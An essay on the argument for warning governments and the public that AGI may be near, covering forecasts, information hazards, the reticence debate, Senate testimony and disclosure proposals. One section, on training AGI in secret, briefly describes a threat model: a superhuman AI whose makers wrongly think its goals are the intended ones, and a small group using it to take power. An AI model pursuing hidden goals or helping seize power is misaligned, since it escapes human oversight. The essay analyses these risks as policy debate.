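# The democratic-preparedness argument for telling governments and the public that AGI may be near

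## Short timelines and the reasons for keeping quiet about them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system at least as good as skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. Experts disagree widely about when, or whether, anyone will build one. Some have short timelines, meaning they think there is a substantial chance that AGI will arrive within about ten years, often within five. For a long time, many of these people avoided saying so in public because they feared the news would speed up a race to build AGI. Proponents of the democratic-preparedness argument think this silence was a mistake. They argue that AI companies and their investors already expected AGI soon and were acting on that expectation, so silence mainly kept legislators, civil servants and ordinary citizens uninformed and left them less time to prepare. Still, some of the reasons for keeping quiet were good.

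### What a timeline forecast claims

A timeline is a probability distribution over the years in which AGI might arrive. People usually quote only its median, the year by which they think arrival is as likely as not. The user alexrjl objected to this habit in a comment on *AGI Timelines in Governance* (2022), a forum post by Siméon Campos (simeon_c). He pointed out that moving a median by two years changes the chance of AGI by any particular year by only a few percentage points. Someone whose median is 2045 may still think AGI by 2032 is likely enough to plan for.

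In 2026 the best-known median forecasts lay more than twenty years apart. The early one came from a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee. In April the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Much of the change came from a benchmark run by METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities. METR measures software tasks by how long they take a human expert, and estimates how long a task can be before AI models fail too often. The forecasters had assumed that this length doubled every five and a half months. Kokotajlo now put the doubling time at four months and Lifland at four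 and a half.

By August the forecasters preferred a different method, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives a simple version of it. This version defines uplift as the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially, and estimates when uplift will reach the level of an automated coder. Kokotajlo's median guesses were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20. Uplift minus one would therefore grow from 1 to 19 in a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, reaching the target in spring 2028.

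The starting value is uncertain. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considers too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an internal survey, Anthropic's staff put the figure at about 4. The same calculation gives spring 2029 starting from 1.2 and autumn 2027 starting from 4, so the disagreement over how much AI helps today moves the date by less than two years. Whether the doubling continues matters far more. The August forecasts also assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible and that no government slows it, so they leave out one possible response to a public warning.

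The late median comes from a monthly panel of AI scientists, industry figures, economists and policy researchers, whose April and May forecasts appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert saw an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists will agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, gave 2047. Multiplying 80% by 25% puts the experts' overall chance of AGI by 2039 at about 20%, though this is only a rough guide because the numbers are medians of separate questions.

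The 2028 and 2050 forecasts are for different events. An automated coder has to replace one profession in one kind of company. The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI has to be on the market and outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. That bar is higher than "as good as skilled humans". The AI Futures Project's definition of "AGI" requires even more skill, since the AI must be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. None of the project's forecasters expects AGI in this sense to arrive at the same time as the automated coder.

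Some disagreement remains even after the definitions are clarified. Brendan Halstead, the third AI Futures forecaster, thinks a gap of five years or more between the automated coder and the top-expert AI is quite unlikely, given that AI would speed up work on hardware. Most of the Institute's experts evidently expect slower progress. A small piece of evidence suggests their forecasts may be too slow. The median expert predicted that the longest software task any AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026 would be 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR posted a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That is a single measure of programming, and it settles little about the rest of the economy.

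AGI forecasts can be hard to interpret even when forecasters try to define the term precisely. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, argues that the definition on the prediction site Metaculus is too strict in one way, because slow progress in robotics could delay the date it is met, and too lax in another, because a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs. *Broad Timelines*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an example of how a definition based on remote jobs can be too strict. If AGI means replacing 99% of today's remote jobs, the forecast may come to depend on the few jobs that the law or personal ties reserve for humans, which has nothing to do with why people care about the date.

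### How true information can do harm

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the terms people usually use to discuss the danger of sharing information. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. An obvious example is publishing the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, which Bostrom calls a data hazard. An idea hazard needs less detail. The idea of making a bomb from nuclear fission, for example, may be all that a competent team needs.

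An attention hazard arises when drawing attention to a potent idea raises the risk, even though the idea is already public. For example, everyone in a seaside village knows that the holiday cottages stand empty in February, but a front-page story in the local paper about how easy they would be to rob could alert a burglar two towns away who had never thought about the village. As Bostrom describes it, an adversary has to search through countless ways to do harm to find the most effective ones, and publicity shortens that search.

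A public statement that AGI is near fits this category better than the other two, since the idea of human-level AI had been in print for decades. The fit is imperfect because the burglar means harm, whereas a warning about AGI might prompt action from investors seeking returns and defence ministries seeking security. Bostrom covers such cases under a separate heading, for harm that competitors do one another unintentionally.

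The label doesn't settle whether information should be withheld, because Bostrom says he is cataloguing harms and has not weighed them against the benefits of information. He also warns that clumsy suppression backfires, citing *Spycatcher*, a dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

### The case for reticence

The clearest first-hand account of the fear comes from Holden Karnofsky, who at the time helped to run Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk. *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* (Karnofsky, January 2023) tells a simplified story in which you try to convince a friend that AI could become enormously powerful within your lifetimes, and that building it too hastily could be dangerous. You start with the power, because the danger won't interest him unless he believes AI could be that powerful. But the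 power is much easier to understand than the danger, so he grasps only the power and sets out to make sure that people he likes build it first.

Karnofsky describes this as a "competition" frame, in which what matters is who builds powerful AI first, prevailing over a "caution" frame, in which everybody may lose. He worried most about governments, especially national security circles, which he saw as preoccupied with staying ahead of other countries and much less interested in dangers that all countries share. He therefore listed the message that powerful AI is important and may come soon among those that are risky to spread in isolation. He also listed vague talk of danger, because "dangerous" tends to imply "powerful".

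Karnofsky wrote that he had watched something like the story happen "in multiple significant instances" but that he shouldn't give examples. His claim may well be true, and discretion may have been the right choice, but readers cannot check it. The case for reticence often has this weakness, because the people best placed to support it are keeping confidences.

He did not advocate silence either. He had already published a long series arguing that this could be the most important century in history because of AI, and he rejected the view that raising awareness had done more harm than good so far. He thought that without those efforts there would be almost no community working on the risks. But he deliberately held back. He chose the word "century" partly because it would excite the wrong people less than a nearer date, and he raised the problem of AI systems with dangerous goals of their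 own before he discussed timing. He accepted podcast invitations but did not seek them. He did not claim to have got all the trade-offs right. A month later, in *How major governments can help with the most important century*, Karnofsky (2023) similarly argued that governments could be crucial in the long run but that it was "probably best to proceed with caution".

Campos had gone further in December 2022, advising that if AGI was likely before 2030, it made sense to avoid publicising its risks to the general public. He argued that nobody can easily explain why AI is dangerous without explaining why it is powerful, and governments might take in only the part about power and enter the race. He also reasoned that policy is slow and that seven years would probably be too few to shift public opinion and then legislation, so a warning would do little to help countries prepare. He put 70% on national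 policy having no strong positive effect before 2030. If AGI were further off, governments would find out anyway and there would be less to lose by telling them. His case therefore grows stronger as the expected date gets closer, which is awkward for the preparedness argument. Defenders of telling governments and the public start from the same short timeline and conclude that there is no time to waste. The disagreement is largely about whether institutions can do anything useful in a few years.

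Campos was only 60% confident that avoiding publicity mattered more if AGI came before 2030 than if it came after. He also limited his advice to avoid publicity to the period when governments knew little about AGI. Once they were discussing it, he thought talking about accidents was probably a good strategy. That condition probably no longer held in Washington by 30 September 2026, when Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee, as the AI Futures Project recorded.

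Some people had a more personal reason to keep quiet, the fear of looking foolish. Bostrom calls this a signaling hazard. Serious academics may avoid a subject that attracts crackpots because they would look like crackpots too, and society then loses the work of its ablest researchers. Companies raising money also benefit from the belief that AGI is close, so listeners may not be able to tell a warning from a sales pitch. A forecaster who names a year that then passes uneventfully will also find it harder to convince people the next time.

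The worry that people will dismiss the forecast as hype is in tension with the fear of a race, since a listener who dismisses the forecast will not rush to build AGI because of it. Both can happen only if audiences react differently, with voters and legislators dismissing the forecast while investors and generals take it seriously. For someone with short timelines, that would be the worst result of speaking, and it isn't far-fetched.

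*The AI safety movement needs normies*, a 2026 article in the AI publication Transformer, says that for years the field's researchers talked to executives and the policymakers they could reach, but avoided wider public and political attention for fear of sparking a race. The article criticizes this habit but grants that the fear "wasn't paranoid", since Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* partly motivated the founding of OpenAI. This is a journalist's retrospective, but it cites a survey that points the same way. When 17 prominent experts were asked about the AI safety community's big mistakes, they complained most about overly theoretical argument and insularity, and a couple of them blamed an urge to dismiss public outreach. Those complaints are about insularity in general and don't show how many people kept short timelines to themselves. The article does suggest that a few well-connected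 officials heard what the public did not.

### Silence, secrecy and know-how

Reticence means choosing not to volunteer or publicise a belief, whereas secrecy means actively keeping information from others, as a company does when it hides what an unreleased model can do. Karnofsky was reticent, because anyone who looked up his essays could learn what he thought. The difference matters for blame because secrecy keeps information even from a citizen or legislator who asks for it, while reticence wrongs people only if someone had a duty to speak up unprompted.

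Some people keep quiet about short timelines because their employer restricts what they can say. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a blog post about Kokotajlo's best-known scenario, recalls that OpenAI limited how far he could speculate in public while he worked there. He had promised a sequel to an earlier forecast, but it did not appear until he had left and founded his own group. Readers waiting for the sequel could not have known whether he was withholding it out of prudence or because of his employer.

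A forecast date also differs from technical knowledge that would help someone build AGI, though explaining a forecast can reveal such knowledge. A researcher may expect AGI soon because she thinks two known techniques would work well together, and she cannot fully explain her forecast without giving the idea away. She can still publish her probabilities and say how much of her confidence rests on reasons she is withholding. Many forecasts don't have this problem. The AI Futures updates, for example, rest mostly on benchmark results, company revenue and staff surveys, and don't explain how to train a better model.

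An outsider's prediction of AGI in mid-2028 gives a rival company's engineers no technical help, though it might persuade their employer to double the budget if the employer did not already believe it. A forecast from inside a frontier lab, one of the companies that build the most capable general AI models, is a harder case. Bostrom notes that merely demonstrating that something is possible, as with the nuclear bomb, can make others more likely to succeed in copying it. An insider's prediction falls well short of a demonstration, but rivals may suspect that it reflects results they have not seen.

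## The argument for telling, premise by premise

People who expect AGI soon and want to say so have a partly practical, partly moral answer to the fear of a race. They usually make the argument in pieces, but the full version is as follows.

1. AGI within about ten years is likely enough to justify acting now.
2. Frontier labs and their investors already act on that expectation.
3. Most legislators, civil servants and citizens do not know of it.
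4. If someone tells them, they can prepare.
5. They are entitled to a say in whether and how anyone builds AGI.
6. Telling them adds little to a race that is already under way.

Therefore, people who expect AGI soon should tell governments and the public.

### What each premise claims

The argument does not require AGI soon to be more likely than not, because uncertainty alone can justify preparing. Governments stockpile vaccines without expecting a pandemic next year. In TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), the policy analyst Dean Ball and Kokotajlo wrote that some forecasters expected the next decade of AI to matter about as much as word processing did, while others expected AGI, and that they were deeply unsure. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* rejects the premise. It treats AI as a tool that people can and should keep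 under control for the foreseeable future, and drastic policy as unnecessary.

The main evidence that labs act on the expectation that AGI may be near comes from insiders. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the frontier lab Anthropic, told a conference in Berkeley that the labs were "putting our money down on this prediction". Clark (2025), in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, put that year's spending on infrastructure for AI training at tens of billions of dollars and expected hundreds of billions the next. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that his scenario AI 2027 seemed less wild to people inside the labs, because many of them, though not all, expected something like it. Spending is weaker evidence than it looks, since a company can earn a return on data centres by selling software that falls well short of AGI, and some investors may be betting on that.

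When defenders say that officials and citizens do not know AGI may be near, they could mean that people haven't heard the forecast, or that they have heard it and don't believe it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes disbelief in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He recalls that his company strongly suspected AI would reshape the whole policy landscape within a few years, but most policymakers were hard to convince. People who looked only at what AI could do at the time saw something closer to a consumer app or cryptocurrency. If disbelief is the problem, another forecast will do little unless it comes from someone listeners trust or with evidence they can check.

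Clark doubts the premise for a different reason. He told his Berkeley audience that "generally, people know what's going on" and that the labs ought to listen to them more. His example was a relative, a schoolteacher, who had dreamed of being stuck in traffic behind a robot car and screaming at it to no effect. Dread like this is evidence of what people want, but someone can feel it without knowing that several companies expect to build AGI within a few years, and it gives legislators little to use in drafting a law.

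The claim that institutions can prepare is harder to assess, because it depends on what they would do. Amodei thinks even a willing government would have struggled to design good policies in 2023 or 2024, since nobody knew what form the risks would take. Laws written then might have created pointless paperwork while missing the main dangers. Clark (2025), in *What if the timelines are correct?*, separates measures that help whether powerful AI arrives in 2030 or 2040 from measures that a government would regret if the forecast proved wrong. The first group includes independent testing organisations and better monitoring of the economy, and the second includes compulsory testing before release. He thought the first group would almost certainly not be enough if powerful AI arrived in 2026 or 2027.

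This distinction is awkward for the preparedness argument. Anyone can argue for the safe measures without mentioning a date, as Clark had been doing. Telling people about short timelines therefore matters most for measures that would be serious mistakes if the timelines were wrong. By June 2026 Amodei had come to favour compulsory testing, but he justified it mainly by risks that he said had already appeared.

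### Preparation and legitimacy

The premises support the conclusion in two separate ways, and a reader can accept one without the other.

The preparation strand predicts that early warning will give institutions time to prepare, that they will use some of it, and that things will go better as a result. This requires a real chance of AGI soon, an audience that has not already absorbed the news, and some ability to prepare. The benefit of preparing must also outweigh the harm from speeding up the race. That is a weaker requirement than the claim that telling speeds up the race only a little. A noticeable acceleration might be acceptable if institutions prepared very well, but even a slight one would be too much if they did nothing with the warning.

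The beliefs of labs and investors strengthen this strand of the argument by making it more plausible that the race is under way regardless. The strand does not strictly depend on them, since a warning could help a government even if no company had ever thought of building AGI.

The legitimacy strand holds that people are owed a fair chance to know about and influence the decisions that bind them. A decision made without that chance lacks legitimacy, and nobody can influence a decision they have not heard about. In *AGI and Democracy* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alex Pascal, a former White House adviser, make a version of this argument that barely depends on the forecast that AGI may be near. They define AGI as a system that performs any cognitive function at least as well as the median human, which is a lower bar than matching skilled humans. They grant that existing AI is far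 short of this, but they worry that companies are working aggressively to build AGI and expect to succeed within two to five years. A few people at a few companies are therefore making a choice that would affect everyone, which Lazar and Pascal call "self-evidently undemocratic". They want the public to decide whether to build AGI at all, not only which safety rules should apply, and they cite human cloning as a technology that societies chose to hold back.

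This version of the argument can replace the premise that AGI soon is likely enough to matter with a weaker one, that well-funded companies are seriously trying to build it. Similarly, residents of a valley may reasonably demand a hearing about a dam even if they doubt the engineers can finish it.

Even a strong right to know could be overridden if telling people would cause a disaster, so the race still matters to the legitimacy strand. The right also doesn't place the same duty on everyone. An executive who is deciding to build AGI plausibly owes an account to the people it will affect. An outside forecaster who expects the executive to succeed isn't making that decision, so it takes a further argument to show that she must volunteer her opinion.

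### A government that hears the warning and does nothing

Suppose a forecaster fully briefs a government's ministers years before AGI arrives, and they understand her but take no action. The briefing did nothing for preparedness, and if word of it reached the defence ministry and sped up the race to build AGI, it did harm. Briefing the ministers may still have been a reasonable bet, but each government that listens and does nothing makes the next briefing a worse bet.

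The briefing may still have been worth giving under the legitimacy strand of the argument. Voters can fairly hold ministers responsible for choosing to wait if those ministers knew AGI might be near. But voters can do this only if they also find out what the ministers were told, and a government that keeps the briefing to itself only adds a few officials to the group who know.

A real interview with JD Vance, the US Vice President, comes fairly close to this case. In the interview, quoted in the forum post *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, Vance said he had read AI 2027. When the interviewer, Ross Douthat, asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know. According to the post, readers broadly took AI 2027 as a cautionary tale about competition with China, the kind of reading Karnofsky had feared. Vance's reply doesn't show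 whether he believed the scenario or what he did about it afterwards. The exchange counts for almost nothing as preparation, but someone who cares about legitimacy could count it as a small gain that an interviewer asked him the question in public and voters could hear the answer.

Governments can also fail to act without deciding to wait. *Difficulties of Eschatological Policy Making*, another forum post, summarises an essay in which Clark tries to explain why official responses to AI risk look far too small. In Clark's account, each group of experts thinks the other is wildly wrong, and policymakers get little feedback on what they try, and some of that feedback may be misleading. Ministers in that position have heard the warning but cannot tell what to make of it. Voters can still hold them to account for dithering, but the forecaster can hardly claim that the public's representatives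 considered the matter and decided.

### Kokotajlo's case against training AGI in secret

In April 2025, Kokotajlo explained in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* why he had stopped believing in secrecy. He saw a good chance that someone would train AGI, by his group's top-expert standard, before the end of the decade, and he expected its makers to keep it secret for some months by default. He guessed that frontier capabilities typically existed for three to nine months before they were publicly announced. He predicted that the leaders of an AGI project would try to lengthen this gap while using the system to automate their own research, because they would fear a public backlash, competitors racing harder to catch up, and perhaps a government order to stop.

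He offered no data for the estimate of three to nine months, but a gap of that size would matter because AI improves quickly. Suppose that the length of software task AI can complete doubles every four months, as Kokotajlo estimated in 2026, and that the trend holds inside the labs. The best internal system would then handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best system the public knew of if the gap were three months, and nearly five times as long if it were nine. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, also expect frontier companies to put their most advanced systems to work internally first, and see this use as a key source of both benefits and risks.

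Kokotajlo was troubled most by how few people would know. A few dozen staff would have to work out whether the system was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and White House officials would decide which of the staff's worries to take seriously. He thought the most likely result was a superhuman AI whose makers wrongly believed it had the goals they intended. If the makers did get the goals right, the same small group would hold unprecedented power, possibly enough to take over the US government.

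He used to think openness was the greater danger because it would cause an intense race, and the winner would be someone who cut corners on safety or used AGI aggressively to seize power. He gives three reasons for changing his mind.

- To a significant extent, the race is happening anyway. He used to think that announcing milestones would make rivals accelerate, and now expects them to race about as hard as they can regardless. He also expects the Chinese government to find out even if the American public does not, just as the Soviet Union knew of the atomic bomb project while Congress was in the dark.
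- He had thought too simply about openness, as if the only choices were total secrecy and giving everything away. The public could know what the latest systems can do, and outside scientists could study them, while the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, stay out of terrorists' hands.
- He had underestimated the danger of concentrated power. His old plan was for well-meaning people to reach AGI first, and he came to think that the chaos of the situation would tempt even them to abuse their position.

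The old fear is that disclosure would make rivals speed up, and only the claim that they are already racing as fast as they can answers it directly. Partial openness reduces what leaks, and the worry about power is a reason to accept some leakage, but neither shows that rivals would not speed up. One commenter on the forum copy of *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* argued that American companies probably spy on one another less well than foreign intelligence services do, so disclosure could still help one lab catch up with another by showing which line of research works, attracting investment, or letting competitors train their own models on a better model's answers. Another replied that the main question was whether a closer race would make the labs spend less on safety, and how that compared with the benefit of involving outsiders. Neither commenter offered evidence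 on how large the speed-up would be.

Another commenter doubted that publicity would spread power at all. The commenter argued that no mechanism exists for faithfully combining the preferences of all humanity, so if developers tried to set up a democratic process, the government would take it over or the result would be close to random. This is a serious objection to expecting much from public control. It is a weaker objection to the idea that the public is entitled to know, since people have a claim to a say in wars and taxes even though their electoral systems are also badly flawed.

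Kokotajlo concedes that bad actors would learn some things sooner and that companies would have to act very differently from how they would if left alone. He also accepts that the same small, biased group would still make the decisions, although outsiders could criticise them. He thinks adversaries would gain less than people claim, because China would probably know most of it already and explanations of why a model is safe wouldn't help anyone race. In return, he hopes ten to a thousand times as much brainpower would go into looking for dangerous flaws. He says he is not confident in the argument, and even less confident in any particular set of policies.

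### From existing systems to forecasts

The AI Futures Project essay is about labs keeping secret a system they have already built. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 has no such system to disclose, so the essay's argument has to be extended to support announcing forecasts. Kokotajlo evidently accepts that extension, because he had just published AI 2027, and he told 80,000 Hours that he wrote it partly to "wake up the world".

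The extension works only if rivals are already racing as fast as they can when the forecast appears, not just when AGI is months away. That is plausible for 2025, when labs were spending tens of billions of dollars on training infrastructure. It is much less plausible for 2022, when Campos was advising people to avoid publicity and a forecast might have reached investors and ministries that had committed very little.

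Forecasters must also persuade people without a working system to show them. They offer a judgment that other experts dispute, while a lab that reveals a new model can publish test results. Amodei says the evidence of AI's power became undeniable only in the months before June 2026. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that showed how much frontier AI could threaten cybersecurity. He has an interest in describing his own company's product as momentous, but his account suggests that demonstrations moved officials more than predictions had.

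A forecast can also turn out wrong, unlike an accurate report about an existing model. Clark similarly worried that someone who publicises specific misuses of AI will look like Chicken Little if the warning does not come true.

Forecasts have a large advantage because they come earlier. Amodei says that Congress can take several years to act. If a lab announced AGI on the day it finished training, legislators would have almost no lead time, and closing a nine-month gap would give them only nine more months. Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues in Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* that companies should disclose capabilities closer to when they notice them, so that the public has longer to prepare. The article also recommends that companies publish their projections of risk over the coming months and years. If earlier notice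 is better, notice before the capability exists should be better still, provided it is reliable enough to act on.

### Pausing and catastrophe

Someone can accept the argument for telling governments and the public that AGI may be near without believing that development should stop or that disaster is coming, although listeners may hear "AGI is near" as either claim.

Ball and Kokotajlo continued to disagree about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, but both wanted the labs to tell the public what their systems could do. They wrote in TIME that democratic deliberation is impossible when the public has no idea what the labs are building, and that a misinformed public might pass foolish laws or fail to pass necessary ones. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* supports disclosure while acknowledging that people differ on whether and when AI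 could pose catastrophic risks. In June 2026 Amodei went beyond disclosure and asked for compulsory testing and a government power to block dangerous models, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft, but he did not ask for a halt to development. Labs have a commercial reason to prefer disclosure to a pause, so their support is poor evidence that disclosure is enough.

Anyone who appeals to legitimacy has to accept that the public might want AGI sooner. Lazar and Pascal consider this possibility and suggest that a country which chose AGI could build a strong public research effort alongside the private labs. A campaigner who would speak only if she expected voters to choose a pause is basing her argument on the result she hopes for rather than on the public's right to decide.

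Institutions may need warning even if AGI turns out well. Amodei notes that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the American or European approval process, and he expects AI to produce far more candidates than regulators can handle. Regulators could prepare by deciding now when they would accept a computer simulation in place of, say, an animal test. Lazar and Pascal argue that if AGI governed better than people do, communities would be strongly tempted to let it make their rules and then set their priorities, and might give up self-government without ever choosing to.

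Believing that AGI could be catastrophic strengthens both the case for publicity, because preparation is worth more, and the case against it, because a faster race could do more harm. Karnofsky and Kokotajlo both took the danger seriously but came to different conclusions about publicity. Someone who expects AGI soon and expects it to go well has much less to fear from a race, and so has a weaker reason than either of them to keep quiet.

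## How the argument was used from 2023 to 2025

People who made this argument in public rarely set out all six premises. Most relied on one or two, and which ones they used depended a good deal on who was speaking and to whom.

### An investor's essay

Ian Hogarth, a British investor who had backed more than fifty AI start-ups and held a small stake in Anthropic, based his argument on what the companies were doing and on the public's right to a say. In *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, an essay for the Financial Times that April, Hogarth (2023) described a dinner in London at which he asked an AI researcher how far away AGI was. He defined AGI as a system that could produce new scientific knowledge and perform any task a human can, a stricter definition than one limited to cognitive work. "It's possible from now onwards," the researcher replied. Hogarth asked whether the researcher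 shouldn't warn people. The question plainly troubled the man, but Hogarth thought the pace of progress was pulling him along.

Hogarth did not adopt this answer as his own forecast, and noted that other estimates ran from a decade to half a century or more. He objected that a few private companies were making decisions that might affect every life on Earth "without democratic oversight". That objection holds even if AGI is much further away than the researcher thought. He also reported that in 2012 a single AGI start-up had raised $23 million, whereas in 2023 at least eight organisations were raising a combined $20 billion.

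Hogarth urged officials to hold hearings, question AI leaders under oath about their timelines, demand a full record of the security problems they had found, and let independent experts cross-examine them. The oath would help test the suspicion that short timelines are a sales pitch, because an executive who tells investors that AGI is close would have to repeat the claim where lying is a crime, or tone it down. Hogarth thought governments had until the end of 2023 to take control by regulating access to the most advanced chips. But he was gloomy about the chances and expected that only a catastrophe would wake up the public and governments, which would mean that essays like his could do little.

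According to the forum post that reprinted it, the essay was apparently the most-read story on the newspaper's website. Some forum readers disliked the phrase "God-like AI" because it gave critics an easy target. Karnofsky would presumably have worried instead that the phrase draws attention to the technology's power before anything else. Two months later, the British government chose Hogarth to lead its new AI taskforce.

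### Three witnesses and a senator's summary

On 25 July 2023, a US Senate subcommittee held roughly the kind of hearing Hogarth wanted, swearing in Amodei and two computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The three made quite different claims about timing.

In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) told the senators that he used to expect human-level AI in somewhere between a few decades and a century, but now thought a few years to a couple of decades was plausible. By human-level he meant comparable to or stronger than humans on most cognitive tasks. He was most worried about the short end of the range, within about five years, because scientists, regulators and international organisations would probably need much longer than that to deal with the threats. He concluded that governments had to start within months. Campos had made the same observation about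 slow institutions seven months earlier, but concluded that publicity would achieve little.

Russell gave no date, but according to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he said that many researchers saw AGI on the horizon and that language models were a piece of the puzzle. He said about $10 billion a month was going into AGI start-ups, roughly ten times the National Science Foundation's budget for all the sciences it funds. He also estimated that AGI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion and called this "a huge magnet in the future". Figures like these support the premise that companies are already acting. They also draw attention to the size of the prize, which advocates of reticence least wanted politicians to hear about.

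Amodei spent his opening remarks on biological weapons. He thought AI might be able to supply all the missing steps in two to three years, allowing many more people to carry out large-scale attacks. He said the risks from truly autonomous systems were more than two to three years away, but "might not be a whole lot more".

Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, summarized these forecasts by saying that all three witnesses agreed superhuman AI was not decades away and that "We're perhaps just a couple of years away." None of them had said this at the hearing. Amodei's two-to-three-year figure was for biological attacks, and Bengio's range for human-level AI extended to twenty years. Bengio repeated a few minutes later that it might take a couple of decades. Even when a witness carefully states a wide range, listeners can remember only the earliest date and apply it to a different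 event.

The hearing is also a small test of Karnofsky's fear that officials would hear a warning as news of a competition. Amodei had already raised the competition himself, since his first recommendation was to secure the chip supply chain so that the United States could keep its lead. Senator Josh Hawley followed the discussion of superhuman AI by asking where the chips were made and what would happen if China invaded Taiwan, and he called for cutting China out of the supply chain. Amodei then told him that the frightening applications were two or three years away while new chip factories took five to seven, so the United States had to build up its own production faster.

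At the same session, however, Bengio wanted several countries to oversee research on defences against rogue AI, to avoid an arms race. Russell, who had visited China the month before, thought Americans had slightly overstated the threat from its AI developers. Hawley seemed at least as worried about concentrated power at home. He called a world in which one, two or three corporations controlled AI "the true nightmare", a concern close to the legitimacy strand of the argument.

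The next day, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced an industry safety body, the Frontier Model Forum (Glenn, 2023, *The need for AGI regulation*). They had almost certainly begun planning it before the testimony. The hearing had a clearer connection with the framework for AI legislation that Blumenthal and Hawley released before their next hearing, on 12 September. Blumenthal had already told the witnesses that he didn't think a pause in development would happen, because the industry was in a gold rush.

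### The attack on tactical silence

In October 2023 Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, and his colleague Gabriel Alfour published a forum post, *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, criticising people who were still holding back their views on AGI. They said they kept meeting safety researchers, investors and politicians who thought it would be good if progress towards AGI stopped, but believed this was infeasible. So these people argued in public for something milder, and kept quiet about wanting a stop so that others would take them seriously. Leahy and Alfour called this lying, even if every sentence was true, because it predictably left listeners with a false belief.

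They were writing about people who hid a wish to stop AGI. They said little about dates, but their test can apply to dates too. A researcher who expects AGI in five years but talks to a minister only about "long-term risks" misleads the minister by keeping quiet about that expectation. Karnofsky's use of "century" is a harder case, since it could have misled only a casual reader.

The post also says that, besides leaving the public uninformed, moderates who keep their real views to themselves make anyone who speaks plainly look like a crank. Leahy and Alfour complained that people kept telling them they were a minority, since better-connected members of the field endorsed responsible scaling policies, under which a lab promises stronger safeguards as its models become more capable.

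Paul Christiano, a researcher whom they accused of "the loudest silence", replied that he had never hidden his views. He said he often pointed out that building AI later and more slowly would lower the risk, and usually added that this would be costly and politically hard. Another commenter doubted that the people accused held the belief they were supposedly hiding. He said many of them thought that policies short of a halt could bring the risk of catastrophe below 10%. Outsiders can't easily tell tactical silence from honest disagreement, so the accusation is hard to prove.

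Commenters also complained about an anonymous campaign, Control AI, which had sent a truck round London's Parliament Square showing a video of Christiano's estimates of the danger. Its website later named a Conjecture employee as its director, but a commenter noted that it had not done so on 18 October. The omission was awkward for the two authors, who also worked at Conjecture and were demanding candour from others.

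### A prime minister promises honesty

On 26 October 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, made openness about AI the theme of a speech at the Royal Society. He said that the easy speech would have been about the opportunities (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). The UK Government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* described the right thing to do as "being honest with people about the risks". The government published its own analysis the same day in a three-part report.

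That report gave dates only for fairly ordinary harms. According to The Independent, the Government Office for Science expected AI to make cyber-attacks, scams and fraud more frequent and more sophisticated by 2025, and could not rule out a wider threat to humanity. Sunak went further in the speech. Heale (2023), in *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI*, reported that he spoke of humanity losing control of AI to a "superintelligence", with extinction as a possible result. Sunak gave no date for this risk and told his listeners that they need not lose sleep over it yet.

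Here a head of government told citizens something he thought they ought to know, which satisfies part of the legitimacy strand. But a government can be open in this way and still make every decision itself, and he did not ask citizens to decide anything. He said the purpose of addressing people's fears was to give them "peace of mind that we will keep you safe".

Matthew Gill and Paul Shepley of the Institute for Government, a London think tank, also saw a gap in preparedness. In *Government – and society – must be ready to adapt to artificial intelligence* (2023), they pointed out that the summit Sunak was about to host would concentrate on international risk and regulation. They wanted ministers to give much more attention to preparing Britain itself.

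### Employees ask for permission to speak

By 2024 some of the insiders whom Hogarth had written about were speaking under their own names. On 4 June thirteen current and former lab employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). They asked for the freedom to tell the public about risks, but did not forecast when AGI would arrive.

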